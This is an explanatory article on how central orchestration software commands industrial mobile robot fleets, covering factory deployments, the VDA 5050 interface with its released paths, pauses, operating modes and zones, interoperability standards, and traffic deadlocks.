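# Industrial Robot Fleets: Central Orchestration and Human Oversight on the Factory Floor

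## What are robot fleets and the systems that run them?

An industrial robot fleet is a group of robots that share a site and get their jobs from the same software. In factories, most of these robots carry loads such as bins of screws, racks of bumpers or whole pallets. The orchestration system is the central software that assigns the jobs, controls traffic and reports the state of each robot. Suppliers also sell it as a "fleet manager" or "traffic control". A few people monitor the system on screens, while many more walk and drive among the robots without ever seeing them on those screens.

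### One delivery in a car plant

BMW's plant in Regensburg, Germany, finishes a car every 57 seconds, each built to a customer's order. When a container of parts on the line runs empty, a worker turns the frame that holds it, which trips a lever. BMW Group's *Intelligently connected factory*, a press release from October 2024, describes how this sends a signal to the company's cloud-based orchestration system, Automated Transport Services, which dispatches a vehicle along a route that depends on the delivery's urgency. The system commands nearly 50 automated tugger trains (small tractors that pull trailers) and more than 140 flat robots that carry loads of up to a tonne. Together they make about 10,000 deliveries each workday, or roughly seven for every car at full output. Many of the parts fit only one car, so they must arrive in the order of the cars on the line. Thomas Dietz, who works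 on the plant's logistics, warns in the release that even a brief failure to supply them would stop production.

A smaller installation at a Volvo truck plant shows more clearly what happens between that order and the robot's movement. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes how six robots there carry mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line, up to 130 times a day, through aisles shared with pedestrians and manually driven trucks.

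The request starts in the production software, the system that tracks what the line needs. In the authors' notation a transport task is τ = [A, B, T_A, T_B]: a start, a destination, and for each of them a window of time in which the robot may arrive. The orchestration system then picks a robot and a route. (At Volvo this step is cruder than the notation suggests: the next free robot in a queue takes the job and follows a road network that someone drew by hand.)

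The edge server is a computer on or near the site that does work the robots or a distant data centre would otherwise do. Volvo's is a small cluster of machines with graphics processors, which also runs the orchestration software. Fifteen ceiling cameras send it images. Once a second, the server finds each robot by a printed marker on the robot's body, and ten times a second it labels every five-centimetre square of floor as free or occupied. It uses this information to plan the robots' motion, then sends them the plan over Wi-Fi as waypoints and simple commands.

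The robot controller, here a pair of cheap microcontrollers, turns the waypoints into motor speeds. Between position fixes, which arrive once a second, it estimates the robot's position from how far the motors have turned. Finally, the safety hardware, a short-range radar and a pressure-sensitive bumper, triggers emergency braking on the robot itself.

### The machines

The oldest kind of mobile robot, the automated guided vehicle (AGV), follows a line marked by a magnetic strip, a buried wire or a row of floor markers. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) navigates freely. It usually carries a laser scanner or cameras, builds a map while locating itself on it (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM), and can plan its own route.

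The distinction between AGVs and AMRs is less sharp on the factory floor than the names suggest. ABB's *Leaders in offering quality intralogistics solutions* describes 60 tug robots at a Ford engine plant that use either magnetic guidance or SLAM. Volvo's robots don't follow a strip and count as AMRs, but they never leave their assigned route. If a pallet blocks the way, they stop until somebody moves it. BMW's flat robots drive around the obstacle when oncoming traffic permits.

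Automated forklifts lift pallets as well as carrying them, and they are much bulkier than the robots that slide under a shelf to carry it. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) gives sizes and speeds for a mixed warehouse fleet. A loaded forklift measures 2.10 by 1.20 metres, reaches 1.6 metres per second and needs a turning radius of 1.6 metres. A shelf-carrying robot is 0.76 metres square and turns on the spot. The mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a driving base, is the slowest of the three in this fleet, at 1.0 metre per second.

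Fixed arms weld, sort or pick at one station, and they matter to orchestration mainly because mobile robots have to bring them work. Humanoids have two arms and a roughly human build so that they can use workplaces laid out for people. Some, such as Hexagon Robotics' Aeon, have wheels instead of legs.

### Several makers, several screens

A plant that needs tugger trains, forklifts and flat carriers often buys them from different companies in different years. Regensburg has also added a transporter for its press shop that carries 55 tonnes. Each maker tends to supply its own control software with its own map and screen. Nokia Bell Labs' *Cloud-Enhanced Cognitive Robotics* calls the result siloed automation, in which each system plans without information about the others' plans. Two vehicles from different makers can arrive at the same crossing with no shared software to determine which goes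 first.

The usual remedy is another layer of software. OTTO Motors, a robot maker, describes a car plant where such a layer sits between the fleet manager and the industrial controllers that run the plant's equipment, and manages intersections, job order and charging. Volkswagen's van plant in Hannover chose a single orchestration system from an outside supplier, SYNAOS. The system controls nearly 100 robots from one maker and 40 tugger trains from another through VDA 5050, a shared interface standard. SYNAOS itself wrote this account, which appears in IoT Use Case's *VDA 5050* (2025).

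Nokia reports that after it introduced a multi-vendor system at its factory in Chennai, India, the average distance per robot mission fell by 28%, and the time per task fell by 40% for the first set of tasks. These are the developer's own before-and-after figures, so other changes in the factory may account for part of the drop. Some improvement is plausible, though, because robots that plan together should get in each other's way less.

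Kiva Systems, founded in Massachusetts in 2003, built squat robots that drove under a shelf unit, lifted it and carried it to a stationary worker. Amazon bought the company in 2012 for about $775 million and took its robots off the open market. Other firms later developed comparable machines, which partly explains the variety of makers. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Amazon's own successor model, Hercules, carries about 567 kilograms and reached six European sites within three months in 2017. Meanwhile, researchers were moving computing off the robots themselves. In 2010 the roboticist James Kuffner presented the idea of "cloud-enabled" humanoids, and the European RoboEarth project (2009 to 2013) built a shared store of maps and object models, along with an engine called Rapyuta for running robot software on remote computers.

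### What runs in the cloud, at the edge and on the robot

"Cloud" normally means a remote data centre, but Brorsson and colleagues use "on-premise cloud" for a cluster inside the factory. A supplier who says "cloud" could mean either, and the computer's distance matters for a moving machine.

Where a decision can be made depends largely on how long it stays valid. In Brorsson and colleagues' planning hierarchy, schedules and routes cover hours, the choice of behaviour (overtake, wait, go to the depot) covers a few minutes at most, and a planned trajectory covers only a few seconds. Below that, a feedback controller continuously corrects the motors. Losing the connection for several seconds may make a trajectory out of date, but it doesn't invalidate a schedule for the whole shift.

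Emergency braking should run on the robot itself, because any delay in receiving a command from a remote computer lengthens the stopping distance. Cao's forklift has a top speed of 1.6 metres per second and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.6 metres to stop from full speed. If a remote command to brake took half a second to arrive (an assumed figure), the forklift would travel another 0.8 metres before it began to slow. If the connection dropped for three seconds, it would travel 4.8 metres before it began to slow.

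Delay can also vary unpredictably, and Brorsson and colleagues single out this variation, called jitter, as a hazard for perception and planning. Factory machinery and vehicles interfere with radio signals, and a robot crossing a large hall has to switch between access points without losing its connection. Standard robots can use only one radio technology at a time, so Nokia Bell Labs puts a box on the robot that moves traffic between wireless networks. Bandwidth is also limited, and many robots together often produce too much raw sensor data to send.

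Designers deal with delay partly by sending commands that remain safe for a while. In the warehouse where Cao tested a coordination method on 100 robots, an edge computer starts a new planning round every ten seconds and spends 0.7 to 1.8 seconds of it planning paths. It releases only a short path to each robot, which the robot must be able to complete without a collision or deadlock. If the robot receives no further commands, it can finish that path and wait.

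Designers can still choose how much sensing and computing to leave on the robot. Volvo stripped its robots of cameras and laser scanners to make them cheap. BMW Group has tried something similar with self-driving forklifts at its Landshut plant, in a research project called "Robot in the Cloud" that began in 2021. The forklifts no longer need complex processors on board, according to Autocar Pro's *How BMW’s Robot In the Cloud is driving autonomous logistics*. This approach makes robots dependent on the network and on whatever replaces the missing sensors. Brorsson and colleagues, who built such a system, call onboard fallbacks essential when something blocks a ceiling camera or a sensor fails.

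Other designs start from the robot. *Combining High Level Scheduling and Low Level Control to Manage Fleets* (2025) pairs a central scheduler with a planner for each robot, which adjusts path and speed to the urgency of the task. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) sets a rule that the robot's own software has authority over execution and the fleet layer has authority over coordination. By design, a robot can operate without the fleet layer, but the fleet layer depends on the robots to carry out any work. In some research systems, the boundary between the two moves during operation. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes an edge server that chooses what to offload based on computing load, network load and energy use.

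### The people

The operator monitors and commands the fleet, usually through a screen and sometimes from another site. The screen can show data that the coordinating software doesn't have. In the small demonstration fleet of *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), the server sends actions to the robots and receives reports when they finish, but only the operator's display collects the robots' positions. Amazon also wants to give its operators an AI assistant, Eluna, which *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presents as a system that helps them make decisions.

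Floor workers are on foot near the robots and may have no access to the orchestration system, only to the controls on the robots themselves. On Volvo's robots, a button on the handle switches to manual mode so that anyone nearby can push the robot aside. When someone switches it back to automatic, it returns to its route. Maintenance technicians repair the robots and free stuck ones, which takes them into places where other staff seldom go.

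The remaining parties are mostly companies. The robot maker supplies the vehicle with its controller and safety hardware. The system integrator makes the robots, software, network and building work together. The employer runs the site, decides who gets training and sets the pace of work. In Hannover these are separate firms. Volkswagen is the employer, MLR supplied the flat robots, and SYNAOS provides the orchestration system. BMW has more than one of these roles, since it developed its flat robots with a Fraunhofer research institute and runs its own traffic control.

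Their interests differ, even among people on the same floor. Two months after the field test at Volvo, researchers questioned four production workers who received the robots' deliveries and four truck drivers who shared the aisles with the robots. The production workers, whom the study calls "operators" in the factory sense, found the robots useful and largely predictable. The drivers had trouble spotting the robots, could not tell what state they were in and reported delays. Safety was rated unsatisfactory, and the complaints included missing training and uncertainty about who had authority. Eight people in one plant are too few to support a general claim, but the split makes sense because the drivers bore most of the nuisance and got little of the benefit.

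### How many robots are at work in late 2026

Amazon has by far the largest fleet in these accounts. Its robotics vice president, Scott Dresser, put it at more than a million robots in October 2026, according to 虎嗅网, which cites an interview in Ars Technica. Most of them move goods. Only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or a parcel, though Amazon plans to more than double that number this year, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The Ukrainian report also puts the company's workforce at over 1.5 million.

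The arms still need people to handle some picks. Vulcan, an arm that reaches into high and low shelf compartments, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 picks (90.9%) between January and March 2025. About 19.4% of requests went to people because the system failed to plan a pick, and each handover could require moving the whole shelf again.

A million robots is a company-wide total, spread over many buildings. A single warehouse in Tracy, California, uses hundreds, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). Car plants use similar numbers or fewer. Regensburg has roughly 190 vehicles and Hannover 140, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported an installation of 98 mobile robots for final assembly at the Chinese carmaker Chery's Kaifeng factory.

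Boston Dynamics measures its fleet by output. Its Stretch robots, mobile arms that empty trailers and shipping containers, have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The robots did this work at customers' sites, but the totals don't show how many robots are in use.

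Large fleets of humanoid robots are still only planned. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik intend to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years. According to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), trials begin in 2027, the first deployment would follow in North America late that year, and the rest depends on meeting agreed targets for performance and safety.

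In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) interviewed Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, about a plan with the parts maker Schaeffler that could reach 1,000 humanoid robots. Robert describes a fleet across several factories, despite the headline. The current work of Hexagon's humanoid, Aeon, with BMW is more modest and includes carrying a spoiler about a hundred feet between lines. BMW was still expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig in June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

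Companies can also stop using systems they have announced. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, in October 2025. On 25 February 2026, the company updated its announcement to say that Blue Jay is no longer in use.

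## How does one system command robots from different makers?

VDA 5050, the interface standard in use at Volkswagen's Hannover plant, comes from two German industry associations, the VDA for carmakers and their suppliers and the VDMA for machine builders. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Its use is voluntary and open to anyone. The account of Hannover predates this version. According to a VDA press release (2026), version 3.0.0 mainly adds rules for robots that plan their own routes and keeps the older method of sending robots along fixed routes.

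Messages use MQTT, a protocol common in industrial equipment. They travel over the plant's wireless network to a broker, a server that passes each message to every program subscribed to its topic. A robot subscribes to its orders, immediate commands, zone maps and answers to its own requests. None of these topics carries the other robots' positions. When two robots from different makers approach the same crossing, the orchestration system, rather than the robots, decides which one drives through and withholds permission from the other.

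When an integrator adds a new type of robot, the robot supplies a factsheet with its size, top speed, braking, load limits and the commands it can carry out. Many fields in the format are optional, and the orchestration system may send a robot only the fields that robot supports. If an order contains a field the robot can't process, the robot must reject the whole order and report an error.

### Orders and released paths

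An order describes a stretch of route as a list of nodes, which are points on the floor, and edges, which connect them. The orchestration system holds the complete road network, including restrictions such as which robots may use which edge, and sends each robot only its own stretch.

Every node and edge in the order is marked as released or not released. The robot is expected to drive the released part, which the specification calls the "base", and must not enter the rest. The base ends at a node called the decision point, where the robot stops unless it has received more of the route by then. The unreleased part, called the "horizon", is only a plan, but it lets the robot prepare for what comes next, for instance by raising its forks before a pick.

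The specification's example is order 1234, which contains the five nodes f, d, g, b and h. Only the first three nodes and the edges between them are released, so the robot starts at f, drives through d and stops at g if it receives no further message.

The orchestration system normally sends an update with the same order number and a higher update number, which lists g, b and h as released and adds a new unreleased node, i. The update leaves out nodes f and d but repeats g, because the new stretch attaches there. The robot accepts the update only if its first node matches the last released node the robot already has.

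This check prevents a lost message from leaving a gap in the robot's route. If the update that releases b and h never arrives and the next one begins at h, the robot rejects the later update because its released path still ends at g, and it waits there.

The orchestration system can change the unreleased part of the path any number of times. For example, it could drop b and h and send the robot from g to another part of the building. It can't change the released path. Wireless messages may arrive late or not at all, so the specification requires the system to assume that the robot has already driven the whole released path.

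Updates also have to arrive before the robot starts to brake. Cao's forklift would begin to brake 1.6 metres before g, so an extension that arrived after that point would delay it even if the way ahead were clear. A robot whose released path is running short can request more by setting a flag in its report.

### How long a robot drives on after the connection breaks

A robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and completes the released path. At constant speed, the time this takes is

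t = d / v

where d is the distance left on the released path and v is the robot's speed. The specification gives no distances for its example, so assume 16 metres from f to d, 24 metres from d to g, and a speed of 1.6 metres per second, the top speed of Cao's forklift.

If the connection breaks just as the robot leaves f, the robot drives the remaining 40 metres in about 26 seconds, including about one extra second for braking. If the connection breaks 12 metres before g, the robot drives for about eight and a half seconds, including braking.

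The update makes the first figure worse. Suppose g to b and b to h are 20 metres each, and the robot receives the update as it passes d and loses its connection immediately afterwards. It now has 24 + 20 + 20 = 64 metres of released path and drives for about 40 seconds.

The specification doesn't cap this figure. It allows an order with no unreleased part, so a supplier could release a whole route at once. On a 150-metre route, the length of the muffler run at Volvo, a robot at the same speed would keep moving for more than a minute and a half.

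During this time the robot's own safety sensors still work, since they don't depend on the broker. But no operator can pause, cancel or redirect the robot over this connection. It also carries out the actions attached to its released nodes, so it might reach g and set down a pallet there while the screen shows it as disconnected.

Even that warning may take a while to appear on the screen. The broker detects the break when the robot's heartbeat signal stops, then publishes a CONNECTION_BROKEN notice that the robot left with it in advance. The specification does not set the heartbeat interval. If detection took ten seconds (an assumed figure), the robot that lost contact at f would be passing d by the time the operator saw the warning. The sensible response is to treat the whole stretch from f to g as occupied and keep other robots off it until contact returns.

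Releasing shorter paths reduces the problem, but robots then stop more often when the network is poor. A plant that wanted no robot to drive for much more than ten seconds without contact could release 16 metres at a time at this speed. The robot would then have to start braking after nine seconds without an extension, so any longer gap in the Wi-Fi would stop it in the aisle. Cao's short paths, chosen to avoid collisions and deadlocks (robots waiting for one another in a circle), also make a lost connection far less troublesome. VDA 5050 allows such paths but does not require them.

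### What the operator's screen can show

Robots report their state at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant happens. For example, a robot sends a report when it passes a node, starts or stops, has a new error, changes operating mode, or detects a person or object in its protective field, the area its safety sensors monitor.

A robot therefore goes at most 30 seconds without reporting, and only when nothing happens to it, such as on a long straight edge. At 1.6 metres per second, it would cover 48 metres in that time. On the example route, it passes a node every 10 to 15 seconds and reports each time. An integrator who wants more frequent position updates can use an optional topic, and the orchestration system can request a new report at any time.

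The report may not arrive. The specification prescribes best-effort delivery for orders, immediate commands, state reports, zone maps and permissions, meaning the sender transmits each message once and MQTT provides no receipt. Only the notice about the connection gets a stronger guarantee. If the report from d were lost in the example, the operator would see nothing between f and g, a gap of 25 seconds.

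The format makes up for this by repetition. Each state report contains the number of the order and of the latest update the robot has accepted, and lists every immediate command it has received, with the progress of each. If the expected number doesn't appear, the orchestration system can send the order again, and a robot that already has it ignores the copy. A command on the operator's screen therefore has at least three stages: sent, received and finished. If the screen shows "cancelled" as soon as somebody clicks the button, it is wrong until the robot stops, and it stays wrong if the message was lost.

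Errors come in four levels. A WARNING needs no immediate attention. An URGENT error, such as a low battery, needs immediate attention, but the robot can carry on. After a CRITICAL error, such as finding no load at the pickup point, the robot stops driving and can't continue its order, but it can accept a new one. After a FATAL error, such as losing track of its own position, the robot can't continue its order or accept a new one until a person intervenes.

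These levels rank errors by whether the robot can keep working, not by danger to people. The specification's example of a WARNING is a dirty laser scanner, a problem that may well clear up without help. A safety officer might want to know about the scanner sooner than about a missing pallet, which ranks two levels higher.

### Pausing, cancelling and taking over

Some commands can't wait until the robot reaches its next node. The orchestration system sends these as "instant actions" on their own topic. Makers can offer many instant actions, but every robot must support three: start a pause, end a pause and cancel the order.

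A pause stops automatic driving wherever the robot is. Actions that can be paused are paused too, and the rest continue. The robot keeps its order and resumes it when the pause ends.

Cancelling is slower and less certain. A robot that navigates freely must stop as soon as possible, but a line-guided one may first drive to the next node where it can stop. Any action that can't be cancelled runs to its end, and the robot reports that the cancellation has finished only after that. The specification calls the procedure unreliable because the command travels over the same network as everything else.

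Suppose somebody spills oil at d after the orchestration system has released f, d and g. The system can't route the robot around d, because d is on the released path. It has to cancel the order, wait until the robot reports that it is idle, and then send a new order that starts from the robot's position. If the robot is line-guided and already between f and d, it may continue to d after the order is cancelled, whereas a pause would stop it before it reached the spill.

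Many robots have a pause button on the body. If the plant's configuration allows it, the orchestration system's command to end a pause can restart a robot that somebody stopped with that button. A worker who presses the button and then kneels in front of the robot is relying on a setting that they probably can't see.

The predefined actions include no command to trigger an emergency stop, but the state report shows whether one is active and whether someone has to reset it at the robot or remotely.

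A person can also take control at the robot. The robot then reports a different operating mode, which determines what happens to its order and what the orchestration system may still send it.

| Operating mode | Who controls the robot | Current order | What the orchestration system may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC | Orchestration system | Robot keeps it | Orders and immediate actions |
| SEMIAUTOMATIC | Orchestration system steers, a person sets the speed | Robot keeps it | Orders and immediate actions |
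| INTERVENED | A person, through the robot's controls | Robot keeps it | Orders for later, and the cancel command |
| MANUAL | A person, through the robot's controls | Robot clears it | Nothing |
| STARTUP | Nobody yet | Robot clears it | Nothing |
| SERVICE | Authorised staff, who can reconfigure it | Robot clears it | Nothing |
| TEACH_IN | A person who teaches it, for example a new map | Robot clears it | Nothing |

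INTERVENED and MANUAL are easy to confuse on the floor, because in both modes a person steers the robot by hand. Someone who has just pushed a robot out of the way needs to know which mode it was in. If the robot goes straight from INTERVENED back to automatic mode, it continues its order, which the orchestration system may have extended in the meantime. After MANUAL, it has no order and waits for one.

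The screen can also be late to show the switch to MANUAL. The robot may not report the new mode until every action in its order has finished or failed, so an action that can't be cancelled delays the report.

### Zones and permission to enter

Nodes and edges suit a robot that follows a line. For a robot that plans its own way between two distant nodes, version 3.0 provides zones, which are marked areas of the map with rules attached.

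The specification defines ten types of area. Some forbid entry, limit speed or allow travel only on prescribed lines. Others set a direction of travel, or make the robot's route planner more or less likely to choose a path through the area. In one type, the robot may change its path only after the orchestration system has approved the new one. Outside such areas, the robot plans its own path but must include it in every state report so that the orchestration system can manage traffic around it.

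Zones take precedence over released nodes, so a robot must not drive to a node on its released path if that node lies in a forbidden zone. A new zone can therefore keep a robot off part of a path that the orchestration system can no longer change.

Zones aren't a fast way to close an aisle, though, for example when a worker has collapsed in it. The orchestration system can't edit the zones that the robots already hold. It has to send a complete new set under a new name, then activate it on each robot with a separate command, and neither message is guaranteed to arrive. A robot that is already in the aisle when the ban takes effect has to stop there and report a CRITICAL error, so it may block the way to the worker. Some robots can't process zones. For those, the orchestration system can leave the aisle out of future orders, but the paths it has already released remain valid.

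A RELEASE zone marks a place that robots may enter only with permission, such as a crossing with manual forklifts. As a robot approaches, it adds a numbered request to its state report. The orchestration system can grant, reject, or queue the request. The robot needs permission even if its order already contains released nodes inside the zone, and it must stay out if no answer arrives in time.

Under this rule, a disconnected robot may stop sooner than calculated earlier. If the example route has a RELEASE zone eight metres beyond d, a robot that loses its connection at f before it has permission for the zone stops at the boundary, after 24 metres and about 15 seconds. Without the zone, it would have driven to g.

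A robot's permission can end in two ways. The orchestration system can revoke it by sending a message, but the message may not arrive, so the system must assume the permission still holds until the robot confirms the revocation. The permission can also have an expiry time, which the orchestration system may extend with further messages. Expiry is more reliable because a robot that has lost its connection can still check the expiry time against its own clock, provided the clock is right.

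What happens to a robot that is already inside depends on a setting of the zone:

- STOP, the default, halts the robot on the spot with a CRITICAL error.
- EVACUATE makes the robot leave the zone by whatever procedure its maker has built in.
- CONTINUE lets the robot carry on along its path as if nothing had changed.

Each setting can be the wrong choice for some zones. A robot that stops under a fire door keeps it from closing. A robot that evacuates starts moving when people may expect it to stand still. With CONTINUE, revoking permission has no effect on robots already in the zone. A technician entering a RELEASE zone therefore can't assume that the robots inside have left, or even stopped, because their permission was revoked.

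The specification also contradicts itself on how a robot should report a revocation. Under the chapter on zones, the robot must delete the revoked request from its report. Under the general chapter on requests, a robot that has already entered the zone must keep the request in its report, marked as revoked, until it has finished stopping or leaving. An orchestration system that waits for the "revoked" mark could therefore wait indefinitely if the robot follows the chapter on zones. Integrators should test this case with every make of robot they connect.

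Manual takeover can also make an occupied zone appear free. When somebody switches a robot to INTERVENED inside a RELEASE zone, the robot must remove its zone request from its report, which normally happens after it has left the zone. An orchestration system that relied only on these requests could send in the next robot while a person was still steering the first one by hand. Under the specification, the system can keep tracking the robot's position and decide on that basis, but this is left to the developer.

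### What VDA 5050 leaves out

The specification's opening pages exclude safety requirements from its scope and state that it "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work, also says that robots have to meet local safety standards separately.

The specification also leaves out traffic logic. Every orchestration system must detect and resolve deadlocks, but suppliers choose how to do this, as they do for routing and priority. Two compliant systems could handle the same crossing quite differently, and traffic might jam under one of them. Lifts, doors and production software need their own interfaces.

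Whoever configures the broker is responsible for security. The text recommends encryption and includes a command for renewing a robot's certificates, but it states that a robot can't verify who sent an immediate action. If an intruder gained permission to publish on the broker, the protocol would give the robots no way to tell the intruder's commands from genuine ones.

The specification doesn't divide responsibility for planning, operation, maintenance or safety among the employer, the integrator, the robot maker and the software supplier, and the associations disclaim liability for its use. If a released path causes a problem, the message log records who sent what, but responsibility for preventing the problem depends on the plant's contracts and the law.

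### Open-RMF, MassRobotics and OpenRobOps

VDA 5050 is designed for a single orchestration system that gives each robot its orders. Sites that keep each maker's own fleet manager need a connection at the level of the fleet managers instead.

Open-RMF is open-source software for coordinating robots from different makers. Open Robotics' *A Common Language for Robot Interoperability* (2021) describes how developers can build it into fleet management or building management systems. The software began in healthcare, and by 2021 its developers were also testing it in other settings, with factories and distribution centres among the intended users. InOrbit's *OpenRobOps + ROS Ecosystem* describes Open-RMF's job as traffic negotiation, which VDA 5050 excludes. But Open-RMF has to work through the fleet managers, so it can only be as precise as the information and control they pass on.

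The standard from MassRobotics, a US business accelerator, is more modest. Under it, robots share their speed, location, direction, health, current task and availability, according to Robotics & Automation News. The robots send this information to any program set up to receive it. *InOrbit Joins MassRobotics and Supports Autonomous Mobile Robot Interoperability Standard*, in Robotics 24/7, describes a free package that sends such messages to any compliant receiver. The messages are enough to show every robot in the building on one map, but an operator who sees two of them heading for the same doorway still has to stop them through each maker's own software.

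OpenRobOps is a program that a robot maker can adopt instead of writing its own fleet manager. The software company InOrbit announced it in February 2026 and released it in September. It collects data from the robots, shows them on a map with live camera pictures, and lets a person drive one remotely. According to AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, a lock gives one user exclusive control of a robot during an intervention. VDA 5050's operating modes show that a person has taken over, but they have no equivalent lock to stop a second person from taking control at another screen.

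InOrbit places OpenRobOps between Open-RMF and ROS, the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for individual robots. In practice the layers overlap. *Interop SIG, 2 April 2026* (2026), a notice on the Open Robotics forum, lists traffic management among the functions that makers keep rebuilding in their own fleet managers, but also credits Open-RMF with standardising traffic negotiation. Geoffrey Biggs, the chief technology officer of Open Robotics, describes OpenRobOps in Robotics 24/7's *InOrbit unveils OpenRobOps open-source fleet manager platform* (2026) as a fleet manager with native support for both ROS and Open-RMF. Developers can also run it on their own servers, which matters to plants that want to keep robot data on site.

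Since then, an international standard, ISO 21423, was published on 14 October 2026. Its published scope covers communication among mobile robots, fleet managers and other equipment, including lifts, alarms and automated doors (ISO, 2026). Like VDA 5050, the standard contains no safety requirements, and it also leaves out navigation. OpenRobOps included an implementation a month before publication, so a buyer should check which draft that implementation follows.

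Control Design's *InOrbit.AI demonstrates multi-vendor robot orchestration and physical AI at Automate 2026* (2026), a company announcement, presents the new standard as a departure from central control, since several fleet managers can coexist and coordinate under it. InOrbit has an interest in that reading because it sells software that sits above other companies' fleet managers, and its chief executive helped write the standard. In *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (2026), the software developer Andrew O'Shei argues that fleets need rules for which robot yields as well as a message format, and that a vendor could adopt the standard only to broadcast positions while keeping traffic control to itself. This is one developer's comment on a blog, but the limits of the MassRobotics standard support it, since robots that only announce where they are can still block each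 other.

China is standardising the same layer separately. A national standard for the data interfaces of robot dispatch systems, GB/T 47864-2026, takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to a company-supplied article on 中华网 (China.com).

### What gets lost in a common format

A maker's own fleet manager can use everything its robots measure, while a shared format carries less and sometimes includes information that the orchestration system isn't supposed to act on. Under VDA 5050, a robot reports whether it is localised. It can also report a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of its position estimate, but only for logs and displays. A maker's own software could slow the robot down as that score fell. An orchestration system that follows the specification has to wait until the robot reports that it is no longer localised, and by then the robot has stopped with a FATAL error and needs a person's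 help.

Makers may also define their own actions for a robot's special abilities, and the Karlsruhe institute stresses that these abilities remain usable. They require what the institute calls onboarding: somebody has to specify for the orchestration system what each new action does and when to use it. This is integration work, which the common format was meant to reduce. If a plant skips it, its robots can do only what the predefined actions allow.

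The label "VDA 5050 compatible" therefore covers robots with a wide range of abilities. One robot may support all ten zone types and share its planned path, while another follows a magnetic strip and can't report its position between nodes. Both can accept order 1234 and drive from f to g. Their factsheets show which of them supports the zone an operator would need to close an aisle in between, so it is best to compare the factsheets before buying.

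## How is traffic in a large fleet controlled, and why does it jam?

VDA 5050 defines how a robot receives its path but leaves the supplier to work out which robot gets which path, and when. Researchers call this problem multi-agent path finding. The software represents the floor as a graph of points and connections, and each robot has a start and a goal. It has to find a path for every robot so that no two robots are at the same point at the same time or swap places along the same connection.

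A warehouse robot that finishes one task gets another, so path planning never ends. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a planner by its throughput, the number of tasks completed per unit of time. No known method is guaranteed to find the best set of paths quickly for a large fleet, so suppliers and researchers use planners that find a good set instead. Some of these need only milliseconds for hundreds of robots.

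A forklift more than two metres long sweeps across several points when it turns, so Cao calculates the whole area that a robot's body covers during a movement, whereas the textbook version treats each robot as a dot. Two movements conflict if their areas, plus a safety margin, overlap.

### How three robots block one another

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, sketches three robots on five sections of track that are one move from a deadlock. In a version with an assumed layout, sections 1, 2 and 3 form a one-way loop, section 5 leads into section 3, and section 4 leads out of it. Each section has room for one robot.

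- Robot A is on section 1 and needs section 2, on its way out through 3 and 4.
- Robot B is on section 2 and needs section 3, also on its way out.
- Robot C is on section 5 and needs section 3, on its way to section 1.

If B moves first, it drives out, A follows, and C then has the loop to itself. If C enters section 3 first, A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. They will stay stuck however long they wait, even though none has broken a collision rule.

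A deadlock requires four conditions, which Edward Coffman and colleagues listed in 1971 for computer programs that compete for resources and which Müller applies to logistics. In a robot fleet, only one robot can use a section at a time, a robot keeps its section while it waits for the next one, nothing can take the section away from it, and the robots wait in a closed circle, each for a section that another holds. Removing any one of these conditions prevents a deadlock.

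Prevention uses the layout to remove a condition for deadlock, for example by making every aisle permanently one-way, but robots then have to take detours. Avoidance keeps the layout and checks each move in advance, in this case holding C on section 5 until A and B have gone. Recovery lets the deadlock happen and then undoes it, perhaps by reversing C to section 5. Reversing works only if no other robot has pulled up behind C.

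In a livelock, robots keep moving but get no closer to their goals. Müller gives the example of two storage machines that approach the same shelf position, both back away to avoid a collision, and then both return. An alarm triggered by stationary robots would not detect this, so the software also has to check whether tasks are being completed. The traffic logic can also loop if it resolves one deadlock by changing which robot waits for which, creates another, and resolves that one by reversing the change.

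### How one delay reaches other robots

Most delays don't end in a deadlock, but they can still affect robots far away. Suppose robot 1 is due to pass a crossing before robot 2, robot 2 another crossing before robot 3, and robot 3 a third before robot 4, with 20 seconds to spare at each. A person then steps in front of robot 1 and holds it up for 120 seconds.

Robot 2 waits 100 seconds, robot 3 waits 80 and robot 4 waits 60. Counting the original two-minute pause, the fleet loses six minutes of robot time, even though robots 3 and 4 may never have been near the person.

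Narrow aisles make congestion worse. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, based on an existing warehouse, 470 of the floor's 691 free cells are in corridors one robot wide. A robot that stops there to pick up a case blocks every robot behind it. In one analysis of the simulated traffic, robots occupied the corridor entrances 89% of the time.

### Reserved zones, timed plans and precedence graphs

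Under zone reservation, a robot must reserve a stretch of floor before entering it, and other robots wait outside. The RELEASE zones of VDA 5050 are one way to do this. Cao grants that such rules are explicit and easy to certify, but they waste space because each reservation has to cover the worst case. They also depend on a hand-designed layout, and scheduling dozens of tasks can take tens of seconds.

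Reservation alone doesn't prevent deadlock. In the example above, A, B and C each held a valid reservation. The integrator would need a further rule, such as allowing no more than two robots on the three-section loop at once, so that one section always stays free.

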